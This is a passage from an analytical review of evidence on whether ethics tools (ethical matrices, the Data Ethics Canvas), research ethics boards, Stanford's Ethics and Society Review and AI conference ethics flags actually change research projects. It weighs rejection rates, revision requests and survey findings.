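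Over 85% of the focus group members said the matrix had helped the discussion, and the rest were neutral. Most participants were very cautious about genetically modified organisms and saw only a limited need for them, against particular long-lasting pollutants. But the manual does not report whether anyone measured participants' views beforehand, so the exercise may not have caused this caution. Mepham and colleagues link it to reviews of Britain's trials of modified crops, to the risks, and to alternatives such as making better use of unmodified organisms. They do not report that the research council dropped or redirected any research as a result of the exercise.

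Scientists have also used a matrix to examine their own responsibility for the consequences of their work, according to the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees. This could lead more directly to substantive change, because researchers can often redesign a project without asking a government or a company. The committees do not say whether any of these scientists redesigned their projects.

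### Radioactive waste and the limits of a grid

Cotton's 2009 paper considers whether British communities could use the matrix to help decide where to put radioactive waste. He drew up a hypothetical matrix with rows for government institutions, the nuclear industry, the community near the site, future generations and the environment. Because he held no workshop, the paper provides no evidence about changed views or decisions, but it is a careful critique of the method.

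The row for the local community illustrates one of Cotton's main complaints. He lists a right of veto under autonomy. He lists compensation under fairness, but warns against bribing a poor community into volunteering. Whether a payment is fair compensation or a bribe surely depends on how free the community is to refuse, which belongs in the autonomy cell. Relations between groups are also hard to record, because each row describes how the technology affects one group in isolation. And a heading such as "local community" hides disagreements within that community.

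Cotton identifies four problems that remain even when participants choose the principles themselves:

- The matrix has no transparent way to justify that choice.
- It covers so few groups and principles that people may overlook whoever is missing.
- It needs a separate process for choosing the groups and showing how they relate to one another.
- It has no way to "close down" a debate, meaning to get from many perspectives to a clear recommendation.

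The lack of a recommendation probably matters most for a deployment decision. An authority that receives a long list of concerns can usually find some that support what it already planned, whereas a clear recommendation against the plan is harder to ignore. A bigger table would address some of the other problems, but it would no longer be easy for a group to fill in. Cotton proposes, but does not test, a sequence of methods to replace the table. Participants would first question experts, then map the affected groups, test principles against their own moral judgements, and turn the results into policy options.

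In his 2014 book, Cotton makes a similar criticism of the Ethical Grid, which David Seedhouse designed for health workers. The grid has twenty boxes in four layers: four core principles, four duties, four kinds of beneficial outcome and eight outside considerations, such as the law. Cotton points out that nothing in ethics requires these numbers. They make a neat square, and users inherit the designer's view of what matters unless they can justify replacing it. Seedhouse himself compares the grid to a hammer or a screwdriver and says it is no substitute for personal judgement.

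### The Data Ethics Canvas

Canvases take less preparation than matrices, and organisations use them on their own projects. The Data Ethics Canvas is a one-page set of questions that the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, first published in 2017. The questions cover where the data come from, whom the project affects, what harm it could do and what the team will do about it. Users can start anywhere and skip questions that seem irrelevant. The ODI counted 3,525 downloads in 2024.

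Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 people for *Brokering Ethics* between January and April 2025 about how they had used the canvas over the previous four years. Most had used it in a workshop where colleagues discussed the questions. The table shows the effects on projects that interviewees described. Some mentioned more than one.

| Reported effect | Interviewees | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|
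| A project did not go ahead because it was too risky | 2 | Stopped |
| A project went ahead because people saw ways to reduce the risks | 5 | Substantive only if the team adopted the safeguards |
| A consultant recommended how to proceed | 3 | Advice |
| Staff referred back to a written list of challenges | 2 | A document that may have influenced later choices |
| Senior decision-makers received an assessment | 1 | Advice |
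| The project's risk register gained new entries | 1 | A document |

These figures count people rather than projects, so they do not show how often the canvas stops anything. A consultant who reported one effect may have run dozens of workshops. The interviewers did not ask for details of specific projects, because organisations worry about their reputations. That probably made people more willing to talk, but it means the original plans cannot be compared with the finished products. No interviewee described a formal evaluation of whether the canvas had led to change, and people who ran workshops for others often did not know what happened afterwards.

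The five accounts of projects going ahead are hard to interpret. The discussion may have turned vague staff worries that would have blocked a worthwhile project into practical safeguards, or an uneasy team may have gone through the questions, felt reassured and carried on as planned.

The sample leans towards people who like the canvas. Seven of the 22 interviewees worked for the ODI, and the researchers found the others through its staff, through referrals and by searching for people who had written about the canvas online. Many led data ethics work in their organisations. Two of the three researchers also work part-time for the ODI, though not on the canvas. Worth and colleagues acknowledge all this, describe their interviewees as "champions" and say that some may have held back criticism. Someone who tried the canvas once and found it useless is unlikely to have taken part. Even in this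 sample, only two people said that the canvas had stopped a project.

Their accounts do suggest how a page of questions might influence a team. Several interviewees valued the canvas because it was short and did not prescribe answers. One used it to justify asking awkward questions, telling colleagues, "We're not just making this stuff up". Another recalled technical staff who had shown no interest in ethics but came to see that they should consider it when analysing and presenting data. This evidence is second-hand, since the researchers did not interview those colleagues.

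Several people found that a workshop of one to three hours was too short to agree on what to do next. One complained that the canvas identifies possible harms but "doesn't link to the enforcement work", and Worth and colleagues conclude that someone with authority over the project has to be involved. A few organisations built the questions into their own rules. One interviewee used the canvas in a workshop with senior staff, which led to compulsory ethics activities and a strict requirement to act on the concerns they raised. The same person was one of the two who said the canvas had stopped a project. Worth and colleagues do not report whether the project was stopped before or after the new rules were introduced, so the rules may have contributed.

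### Four cases in Dutch media

*Responsible AI in Media Organizations* (Harbers, Horsman and colleagues, 2025) reports four case studies at three Dutch media organisations. In each one, participants applied an ethics tool to a real AI application, aiming to improve how the organisation designed, developed or deployed it.

Harbers and colleagues found that people had to select a tool that suited the problem, adapt it and sometimes develop part of it themselves. The organisation also needed some awareness of AI ethics, knowledge of how to reduce harms, and governance that supports responsible AI.

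These findings explain why a canvas that works well in one company may go unused in another. They also make the tool's effect harder to isolate, because an organisation that already understands the risks, knows how to reduce them and has supportive managers might well have improved its application without a canvas. Organisations that lack all three have more to gain from a canvas but are less likely to use it.

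## Do research ethics boards stop or reshape studies?

A study that needs a research ethics board's approval may not legally begin without it, whereas the people who commission an ethical matrix can ignore what the workshop produces. Boards seldom stop a study outright. They often ask for changes, mostly to documents and less often to the study itself.

### From submission to approval

A researcher submits a protocol (the written plan of the study), along with the consent form and any advertisements for volunteers. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* (Kudaibergenova and Jain, 2026) describes how Kyrgyzstan's longest-standing board then reviews the submission. The secretariat checks that the papers are complete, and the chair assigns them to one or more qualified members. These reviewers assess the protocol and present it at a meeting, where the members discuss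 it and vote. They can approve the study, approve it provisionally, send it back for a second full review, or reject it. After a provisional approval, the researchers make the required changes and the chair checks them. Applicants can appeal against a rejection.

Other countries use similar steps with different deadlines. French committees had five weeks to give a first answer when Decullier, Lhéritier and Chapuis examined their files (*The activity of French Research Ethics Committees and characteristics of biomedical research*, 2005). British committees have 60 days to reach an opinion, but the clock stops while researchers revise their applications (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*, 2016), so a request for changes can delay a study by more than the official figures show.

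The boards' power comes from the law. In Italy, for example, a clinical trial can start only after a committee or another competent authority has decided that the expected benefits justify the risks (Benfatto and Drago, 2021, *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity*). Because boards can withhold approval that a project needs, researchers with a grant and a start date have good reason to accept even a request they think is pointless.

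A board has less leverage when the applicant can go elsewhere. The *Plain Language Informed Consent Form Project*, guidance from the University of California, San Francisco, for its researchers, quotes a warning that a company unable to accept a board's wording may decide not to run its study at that site. American companies can also use independent boards, which do not belong to the institution doing the research. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that these boards reviewed 48% of research on certain investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study quickly to satisfy a client. Another had high trust in boards backed by private equity because their staff were well trained and well resourced.

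### How often boards reject a study

In the five countries below, boards rejected at most about one application in twenty. The Thai figures come from *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* (Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues, 2014), which examined 45 months of decisions at Mahidol University's Faculty of Tropical Medicine.

| Country and years | Sample | Decisions | Rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
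| France, 1994 | 976 approved protocols from 25 committees | 31% approved without modification; 57% needed major revisions | 16, excluded from the 976 | Decullier and colleagues |
| Thailand, 2010–2013 | 278 new studies at one faculty | 85% of clinical and 98% of non-clinical studies approved with requests for changes | 2% of clinical and 1% of non-clinical studies | Adams and colleagues |
| Italy, 2014–2018 | 822 opinions by one committee | 54.5% needed no changes; 45.5% needed revision | 20 (2.4%) | Benfatto and Drago |
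| UK, 2015 | Applications to full committee meetings nationwide | 5% approved outright; 19% approved with conditions; 71% had to revise and resubmit | 5% | Dixon-Woods and colleagues |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2018–2022 | 138 applications to one committee | 55.1% approved; 42.8% provisionally approved; three sent back for reconsideration | None | Kudaibergenova and Jain |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The French sample contains only studies that eventually won approval, so its 31% excludes those that did not. The Thai committee also deferred 13% of clinical studies, which is a worse result for the researchers than a request for changes. The Italian figures count opinions rather than trials, and the committee considered at least one trial twice.

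That trial tested a drug for children with recurrent multiple sclerosis, some of whom would have received a placebo. The committee objected that doctors already treated such children with well-established drugs, though these weren't licensed for that use, and that leaving the placebo group untreated would put them at greater risk. It recommended testing whether the new drug was better than one of the existing ones. When the trial was resubmitted, the committee rejected it again because of the placebo. This is a clear case of a board stopping a study as designed, at least at the sites under its authority.

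### What boards ask researchers to change

In the French files, 46% of the 1,438 points that committees wanted changed concerned the information given to patients or how researchers obtained consent. Another 13% concerned who could take part or how many people the study needed, which are changes to the study itself.

Legal and administrative matters were the largest category, the main reason for 30% of the Italian committee's revisions. These were mostly faults in insurance documents, such as dates that did not match the length of the trial, and Benfatto and Drago say they raised no ethical concern. Patient information and consent accounted for 28% and privacy for 14%. Sample size, treatment, inclusion criteria and other parts of the protocol together made up 21%.

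The most detailed evidence comes from a British attempt to speed up review. In 2013 the Health Research Authority, which runs the UK's committees, assigned ethics officers to six of them. The officers looked for problems in each application and tried to agree solutions with the applicant before the meeting. This was meant to help committees approve more studies at first review, with conditions, and send fewer back. Dixon-Woods and colleagues compared the six committees with 18 others and found no statistically significant effect. The six approved about 33% of applications at first review both before and during the experiment.

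One reason was that officers and applicants had not spoken before the meeting in 31 of the 100 cases examined. But committees also sent back applications that needed only minor corrections. One provisional opinion asked for an information sheet in "a less Americanised format". Dixon-Woods and colleagues mention earlier analyses suggesting that committees see listing faults as a way to show their own diligence.

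The researchers also read the minutes and decision letters for 110 applications from before the experiment and 100 from during it. Committees requested revisions for 88% of the earlier applications and 92% of the later ones, averaging more than six requests per application. Of the 1,325 requests, 63% were for changes to documents, 31% were for further information, and 6% were for changes to the study's procedures, protocol or design. Committees requested a change to the protocol in 11–12% of applications and to the study design in 5–7%. These figures cover five of the six committees because the sixth had too few records.

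The committees discussed more than the documents. Before the experiment, members raised a point about the study's design or conduct in 85% of applications. They often asked for more information about the design, so the researchers could satisfy them by defending the original plan.

The Thai committee seems to have intervened more in the research itself. In 61% of studies, it asked researchers to revise their criteria for who could take part, and in 63% it commented on the specimens required. If a committee persuades researchers to take less blood, participants benefit directly. However, Adams and colleagues counted the issues the committee raised, so a request to clarify how much blood a study needs can count the same as a request to take less.

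American boards also pay close attention to consent forms. Lidz and colleagues observed 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions, and the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of them. The panels often requested changes to the research design too. But *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not address ways to reduce that risk, and half of reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Members may sometimes have said nothing because they saw no problem, but weighing risks against benefits is a central part of a board's job, and one would expect boards to discuss it more often than the wording of a form.

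### One study, many boards

Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, recorded how 35 boards, 34 in Germany and one in Austria, handled two real studies. Nineteen boards reviewed a plan to screen children for Fabry disease, an inherited metabolic disorder. The other 16 reviewed a trial of devices that remove blood clots from the brains of stroke patients. The board at each study's coordinating hospital approved the study before the other boards saw the documents.

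No board objected to either study. Fifteen of the 35 asked for changes to the consent documents, and their 65 requests broke down as follows:

| Subject of the request | Number |
|---|---|
| Readability, grammar and usage | 23 |
| Content | 15 |
| Data protection | 11 |
| How researchers obtain consent | 6 |
| Storage of samples | 6 |
| Risks of the intervention | 2 |
| Layout and letterhead | 2 |

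Two boards in each study also asked for a change to the protocol. These four boards wanted clearer wording or raised general scientific points, and none of their suggestions led to an amendment. The number of boards therefore made little difference to the research, but it did affect the timetable, because final decisions took from 0 to 130 days. The order of review probably matters here, because the first review may have caught the main problems. The two coordinating boards made 19 and 15 requests, and no later board made more than ten.

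In other studies, boards have been more willing to ask for changes to the protocol. Kästner and colleagues cite an American asthma trial in which 91% of boards wanted changes to the consent form and 43% wanted changes to the protocol. In an observational study of children with a lung infection, the figures were 62% and 56%. Adams and colleagues mention a comparison of boards in Europe and the United States in which only five of 26 proposals won unanimous approval, and each of the other 21 was rejected by at least one board.

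The same proposal may pass in one place and fail in another. This variation is evidence that boards can affect what happens to a study, but it also raises some doubt about their judgement.

### Consent forms before and after review

Rewriting a consent form does not normally count as a substantive change, because the form describes the study. But people read it before deciding whether to take part, and a clearly stated risk can lead someone to refuse. The value of these revisions therefore depends largely on whether they leave participants better informed.

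Review can make consent forms less readable by the usual measures. American cancer trials often start with a standard consent form from a cooperative group, a network of institutions that runs trials together, and local boards then revise it. *Consent form heterogeneity in cancer trials* (Koyfman, Agre and colleagues, 2013) compared the standard forms with the versions approved at seven academic institutions, using 197 forms from 56 trials. The approved forms averaged 17 pages and a US school grade reading level of 10.3, compared with 13 pages and grade 9.4 for the standard forms. Forms for the same trial differed considerably between institutions.

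Some of the extra pages may contain warnings that patients need, and other hospital staff may have added some of the text. Page counts and reading grades also don't measure what patients understood. But a longer, harder form is a poor result for a process that spends so much time on consent. Paasche-Orlow (2003) had already suggested that boards may inadvertently spread unreadable text.

Consent forms don't always need to be so long. In *Applying a Digital Health Checklist and Readability Tools to Improve Informed Consent*, researchers shortened a board-approved form from 2,464 words to 679 and lowered its reading level from grade 12.6 to 9.2. Review by patients can also lengthen documents. *How to make study documents clear and relevant* compared 99 documents before and after patients reviewed them. The final versions had less jargon but were 154 words longer on average, with no significant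 change in reading grade. Reviewers of any kind may notice missing information more easily than unnecessary text.

Some boards have tried to make consent forms easier to read. Since November 2023, UCSF has returned new applications without review if researchers have altered the fixed plain-language text in its consent template. Researchers must write the other sections at or below an eighth-grade level. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) still describe consent forms in general as long, legalistic and written at an eleventh-grade level, and say that many participants poorly understand the research they are considering.

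### Evidence that review protects participants

The best test of a board would be whether its work reduces the number of participants who are harmed or have their rights violated. In *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, Abbott and Grady (2011) examined 43 studies of American boards. They found inconsistent decisions and inefficient procedures, but no study that evaluated how well boards protect participants.

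Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) searched more widely in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* and found 198 studies of ethics review published between 1979 and 2014. None was a controlled trial, and only seven studied research participants. Most surveyed people, usually board members, or analysed administrative records. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) argues that more studies of staffing, speed and consistency will not show whether boards are effective unless researchers also collect data on participants' welfare and rights.

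The British ethics officer experiment is one of the few controlled studies since then, but it measured approvals and delays. Reviewed research is hard to compare with unreviewed research because the law requires review. Boards are also only one of several safeguards, so it is hard to credit or blame them for what happens to a participant.

About 2,300 research ethics boards operate in the US, and two federal agencies inspect them for compliance with the rules. One agency aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133 inspections of all kinds. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that neither agency had assessed how well boards protect people. It recommended that they bring experts together to find ways of measuring this and use them as appropriate. The agencies held the meetings, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, although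 the government had not adopted any new measure. *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes the first systematic analysis of ten existing instruments for evaluating ethics review.

Sceptics cite the lack of evidence as a reason to doubt the whole system. The Association for Psychological Science article *The IRB Review System* reports finding no hard evidence that screening has reduced problems in research, and raises the possibility that the effort does nothing to protect the public. That may be true, but the lack of evidence only weakly supports it, because so few people have collected the relevant data. Without that data, defenders cannot say how many participants boards have kept from harm.

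It is also often unclear whether researchers do what they promised. In France, 81% of investigators sent their committee no further information after approval, because the law did not require it. The two Thai panels each chose one study a year to visit. When a board persuades researchers to add closer patient monitoring to a protocol, participants benefit only if the researchers carry it out.

### Do few rejections mean that review is working?

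Defenders of ethics boards say rejection rates are low because boards deter some proposals and researchers negotiate revisions to others until the board accepts them. Confirming this explanation requires evidence beyond the rates themselves.

There is strong evidence that ethics boards negotiate with researchers. British committees sent back 71% of applications in 2015 and approved 99.9% of those after revision. Clearly, they normally ask for changes when they are unhappy with a study, and reject it only as a last resort. But most of the requests in the British files were about documents, so the high revision rate exaggerates how much the research changed.

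Researchers might also have made some of the changes anyway. In the French sample, investigators asked to amend 43% of the protocols after approval, most often to change the number of participants or the criteria for including them. Committees sometimes ask for changes to these same features before approval, so they may only have prompted some revisions earlier than researchers would have made them.

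There is much less evidence that review deters researchers. The French committees' lists included 48 protocols that researchers withdrew before approval, three times the number rejected. Some may have withdrawn because of a committee's objections, but researchers also withdraw for other reasons. At the Thai faculty, investigators withdrew six studies because of problems such as funding, feasibility or a change of site. The committee closed eight more after hearing nothing from the researchers for over six months. Researchers never resubmitted one of the three Kyrgyz applications that were sent back for a better design. All of these researchers had applied for review, so their cases provide little evidence about people who never applied.

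Benfatto and Drago report slight evidence that applicants adapt in advance. Between May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and the end of that year, only four of 70 studies needed major revisions over personal data, which they credit to the clearer, common rules. Applicants may have improved how they handled data, or just learned to include the right paragraphs. But the share of studies needing revision rose from 21% in 2014 to 57% in 2018. If applicants were getting better at satisfying the committee, that share should have fallen, unless the committee had become stricter.

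British applicants were not especially careful either. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 87% of applications that were not approved at first review had problems such as missing information, spelling mistakes or contradictions between sections. This suggests that researchers often prepare applications poorly even when they know a board will review them. The prospect of review could still deter them from proposing dangerous experiments, since a researcher can be careless with a form but careful about what to propose.

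Negotiation probably accounts for much of the low rejection rate. Boards may also deter some studies, particularly experiments that any competent researcher would know to be unacceptable, but nobody can tell from these records how many.

### Why boards leave out effects on society

Research ethics review developed after the Second World War to protect research participants, and its criteria still reflect that purpose. The Kyrgyz board's form for reviewers covers risks and benefits to participants, fair selection, consent, safety monitoring, privacy and the protection of vulnerable people. It has no question about what others might do with the results. In the British files, "community issues" made up only 30 of the 2,519 issues committees raised.

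The American rule against considering the long-range effects of a study's findings goes further, but it is partly sensible. Without it, a board could block research on contentious subjects because of its possible influence on public policy, even when participants faced little risk and nobody could know what the results would be.

Boards are also poorly equipped to predict how a technology will affect society. The 16 members of the Thai panel for clinical studies included nine physicians, one social scientist, one lawyer and one layperson. No lay members took part in the Kyrgyz board, although its own procedures required them. Such groups may be well qualified to judge a drug dose or a blood test, but less qualified to judge how the police will use a camera.

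A board with a wider remit would still not control deployment, because its approval covers a study. Once the study is over, a company can sell a product based on the findings, or a city can buy it, without returning to the board. Kudaibergenova and Jain argue that boards reviewing public health research should consider the interests of whole communities as well as individual participants. That would broaden the review but not extend the board's authority to later uses of the results. Stanford University created a separate review for risks to society.

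## Does ethics review change what AI researchers do?

Stanford reviews a project's risks to society before the work begins, while the researchers are waiting for a grant. The leading AI conferences check ethics when researchers submit finished work for publication. In a survey, 58% of the Stanford researchers who responded felt that the review had influenced their design. Among rejected conference papers that later reappeared, only 17% had visible changes to the research itself. The real difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the first is based on researchers' own impressions and the second counts only changes that outsiders could see in a paper.

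### How Stanford ties ethics review to grant money

Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without review by the university's research ethics board, but the researchers often need a grant. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues designed the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) around that need and describe it in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021). The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which runs grant competitions, agreed to release money only after researchers completed the review.

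Researchers submit a short statement, often a single page, with their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and the design decisions that would apply them. The review's designers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

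HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends only those it wants to fund to ethics review. At least two members of a faculty panel read each one, one from the project's broad field and one from outside it. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, though the researchers never see the score. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which can go ahead and which need a written response. One of the chairs handles the correspondence, partly so that panel members can criticise colleagues anonymously. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

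The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, but HAI makes the final decision. Bernstein and colleagues answer worries about academic freedom by pointing out that researchers who dislike the outcome can look for money elsewhere. The panel therefore has leverage over only one source of funds.

### What happened in the first year

The panel reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller "seed" grants. It asked for revisions to all six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%), and three projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had been interested in vetoing several.

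Panel members raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned on 26 of the 35 seed projects. When panels requested revisions, researchers could respond with very different kinds of commitments. A team building AI tutors had to explain how its software would support teachers instead of replacing them and avoid neglecting the students most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present and to testing the software with diverse groups of students. Those would be substantive changes if the original plan did not already include them.

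Another team wanted to develop noninvasive ways of sensing stress at work. The panel asked for specific design features to address the risk of oppressive employers using the technology for surveillance. The researchers replied with plans to protect their data, which did not address what might happen once a company sold the product. They finally promised to explain the privacy features of their design in every paper, and the panel accepted this. Other engineers might copy those features after reading the papers, but the promise changed only how the team would describe its work.

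Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and received answers from 23 projects. The published charts show 26 responses, apparently because some projects sent more than one. Of these, 15 reported that the review had an influence, which gives the headline figure of 58%, but five of the 15 agreed only "somewhat". The 95% confidence interval is 37% to 77%, so the review could have influenced a minority of projects or a large majority.

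Whether a project needed revisions seems to have made little difference to respondents' answers. Four of the six whose projects needed revisions reported an influence, as did 11 of the 20 whose projects needed none. Most respondents did not have to revise, so any effect on them must have come from writing the statement or reading the panel's comments. One engineer recalled the team deciding to spend two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology because "we don't want to be embarrassed" in front of the panel.

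In interviews, four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change to their project, and two of these described significant ones. The largest was in an engineering project on buildings and well-being. After a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel, the team began to reorganise the project around how to build such a system while preserving privacy, with buildings as one application. Bernstein and colleagues count this as a change of research question. The researcher was more tentative, saying that "we might flip our whole research approach" and that the team did not have answers yet.

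It was too early for another six interviewees to identify changes, but they expected the review to influence them. Five did not think the review had changed their design. The last said it might have changed the design, but the panel's concerns were about data collection, which the team had already finished.

These results warrant caution for several reasons. The researchers answered after the review and there was no comparison group, so there is no baseline for how they would have designed their projects without it. A few said they had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The survey also left out the six large grants, all of which the panel had sent back. Most importantly, the evaluation relied on what researchers reported, and nobody compared the original proposals with the finished research.

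### The Stanford review since 2021

The review has since become routine. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reports that the review had covered over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%. The letter says that the panel informs the funder when the available safeguards are too weak for the risks, but does not say how often this has happened or how many projects changed.

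The letter describes one project in which the form itself seems to have alerted the researchers to a danger. They planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While working through the examples in the instructions, they realised that someone could use the algorithm to develop poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel pressed them to do more. After consulting policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, they concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the panel, which started work on a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The letter does not say whether the researchers changed or restricted the algorithm.

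Stanford HAI still required the review in its latest round, the *2026 Seed Grants*, with a deadline in August 2026. The call offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and lists the panel's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria.

### Impact statements, checklists and flags

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where other researchers review each paper and organisers accept only a minority. NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring a statement of "potential broader impact" in 2020. Under the call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, the conference could reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. A year later, the organisers moved broader impact into a checklist that also covered topics such as reproducibility. NeurIPS (2021) presented this as a way to make responsible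 research part of writing a paper.

The current checklist includes a question on whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. *ARA* (2026), a paper about using AI to assess whether research is reproducible, gives a typical response of "Yes" followed by two sentences pointing to the discussion. Authors can answer this question honestly and fully without having changed their research. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the checklist as long, tedious and unseen by readers, and argues that such forms lead researchers to associate ethics statements with bureaucracy.

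Reviewers can do more than authors' own checklists because they can flag a paper for specialist ethics review. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The ethics reviewers often recommended only that authors discuss the issue in the paper, but sometimes they wanted new experiments, a different dataset or limits on releasing data and code. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made the requested changes, and all eight were eventually accepted. They rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically have made the changes before the final deadline. Ethics review directly affected the formal decision on these nine papers, about one in a thousand submissions.

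NAACL, a conference on language technology, had similar results in 2021. Its ethics committee considered about 150 papers, and the chairs accepted seven conditionally, six of which were eventually published. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, most of the conditions were requests for clarification, such as what approval the authors had obtained for research on people.

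Whether a paper gets flagged depends heavily on who reads it. In 2021, NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Some reviewers had flagged papers just because they disliked them. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports real ethical problems in 31 of 81 flagged papers about datasets. Four were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

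In 2023, the share of dataset papers with an ethics flag fell from 25% to 11%. The NeurIPS chairs took this drop, and a smaller one overall, as signs that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. If so, authors may have been fixing problems before submission. But most of the 2022 flags on dataset papers had turned out to be mistaken, so reviewers may instead have become more careful about flagging papers.

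### What authors change after a flag

The best evidence on whether flags affect the research comes from *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied ICLR, another leading AI conference, because it publishes every submission and review, including those for rejected papers. Authors often send a rejected paper to another conference, so the researchers could compare the flagged version with the next public one.

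The researchers collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews and found 2,498 papers flagged for ethics. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Authors had withdrawn or ICLR had rejected 1,857 of them. Titles and co-authors often change between versions, so the researchers searched a database of scholarly publications for likely matches, read the 601 best matches themselves, and confirmed 446 resubmissions.

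For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review and checked the relevant parts of both versions. In the table, "methods" means data, models, evaluations or experimental design, and "procedures" means matters such as consent, oversight and data access.

| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could observe | 217 | 48.7% |
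| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 cases (83%), the authors left the relevant methods and procedures unchanged. In the other 76, they made substantive changes, such as removing details that identified people, adding safety tests, obtaining consent or restricting access to data. The flag did not necessarily cause these changes. The authors may have been planning them anyway, and the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how often that happens.

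Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover a range of concerns and outcomes. At ICLR, authors can reply to reviewers before the decision, and reviewers can then raise their scores. Authors often wrote long replies to the ethical criticism and conceded part of it, but some of those concessions were missing from the versions they submitted elsewhere. The new reviewers might never learn about the original flag, so they had no reason to look for the concessions.

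In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the others discussed technical matters. In one case, the reviewer who emphasised ethics gave the paper a 6, while those who did not mention it gave it a 4 or 5. Researchers who received such reviews would reasonably conclude that they needed to fix the technical problems first.

The researchers invited 25 authors to an interview, and three agreed. One described resubmissions as "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics, and thought peer review mostly filtered out papers. Another cut a contested part of the paper, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. This author still saw the main criticism as one of presentation and called peer review "an editorial process". The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods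 and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. Three people cannot represent all authors, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to talk.

The 17% figure could be too low for several reasons. Nishi and colleagues point out that they may have missed projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. They traced only 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers, and the other 1,411 could include many such cases. If authors dropped, say, 100 of these over an ethical concern, the share with a substantive change would rise to 32%. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, where reviewers were most likely to get the changes they asked for. And if mistaken flags are as common at ICLR as they were at NeurIPS, some of the 217 unchanged papers may have had nothing to fix.

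### How much do timing and leverage explain?

The two studies don't establish that review before funding changes more research than review before publication, even though Stanford's 58% is about three times ICLR's 17%. The Stanford interviews allow a fairer comparison. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed, or 25%, named a concrete change, and six expected to make changes later. Even if those 16 were typical of all applicants, a sample that small is consistent with a true figure for concrete changes anywhere from about 7% to 52%, which includes 17%. The groups also differ, since every ICLR paper had a flag, while many of the Stanford projects raised little concern.

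Timing still likely matters. The Stanford researcher who had already collected the data could not act on the panel's advice, and NeurIPS rejected a paper in 2021 because its authors had too little time to fix it. But late changes are possible. In 62 of the 76 ICLR resubmissions with substantive changes, the authors had changed their methods, which usually means redoing some of the work after writing a complete paper.

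A late review can also influence decisions the authors have not yet made, such as whether to release their data. For example, *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) quotes the rules of a leading security conference, which expects authors who find a flaw in a product to tell its maker, typically 45 to 90 days before publication. This gives the maker time to protect its customers, even though the research is already finished.

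The lost concessions at ICLR are easier to explain by leverage than by timing. The research was already complete when the authors replied to their reviewers, but by the time they resubmitted it, those reviewers could no longer affect its acceptance. By contrast, the eight conditionally accepted NeurIPS papers still needed the chairs' approval, and all of them met the conditions. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to make authors disclose earlier flags in confidence, so that scrutiny continues after a rejection. They also suggest an ethics review before authors submit the full paper.

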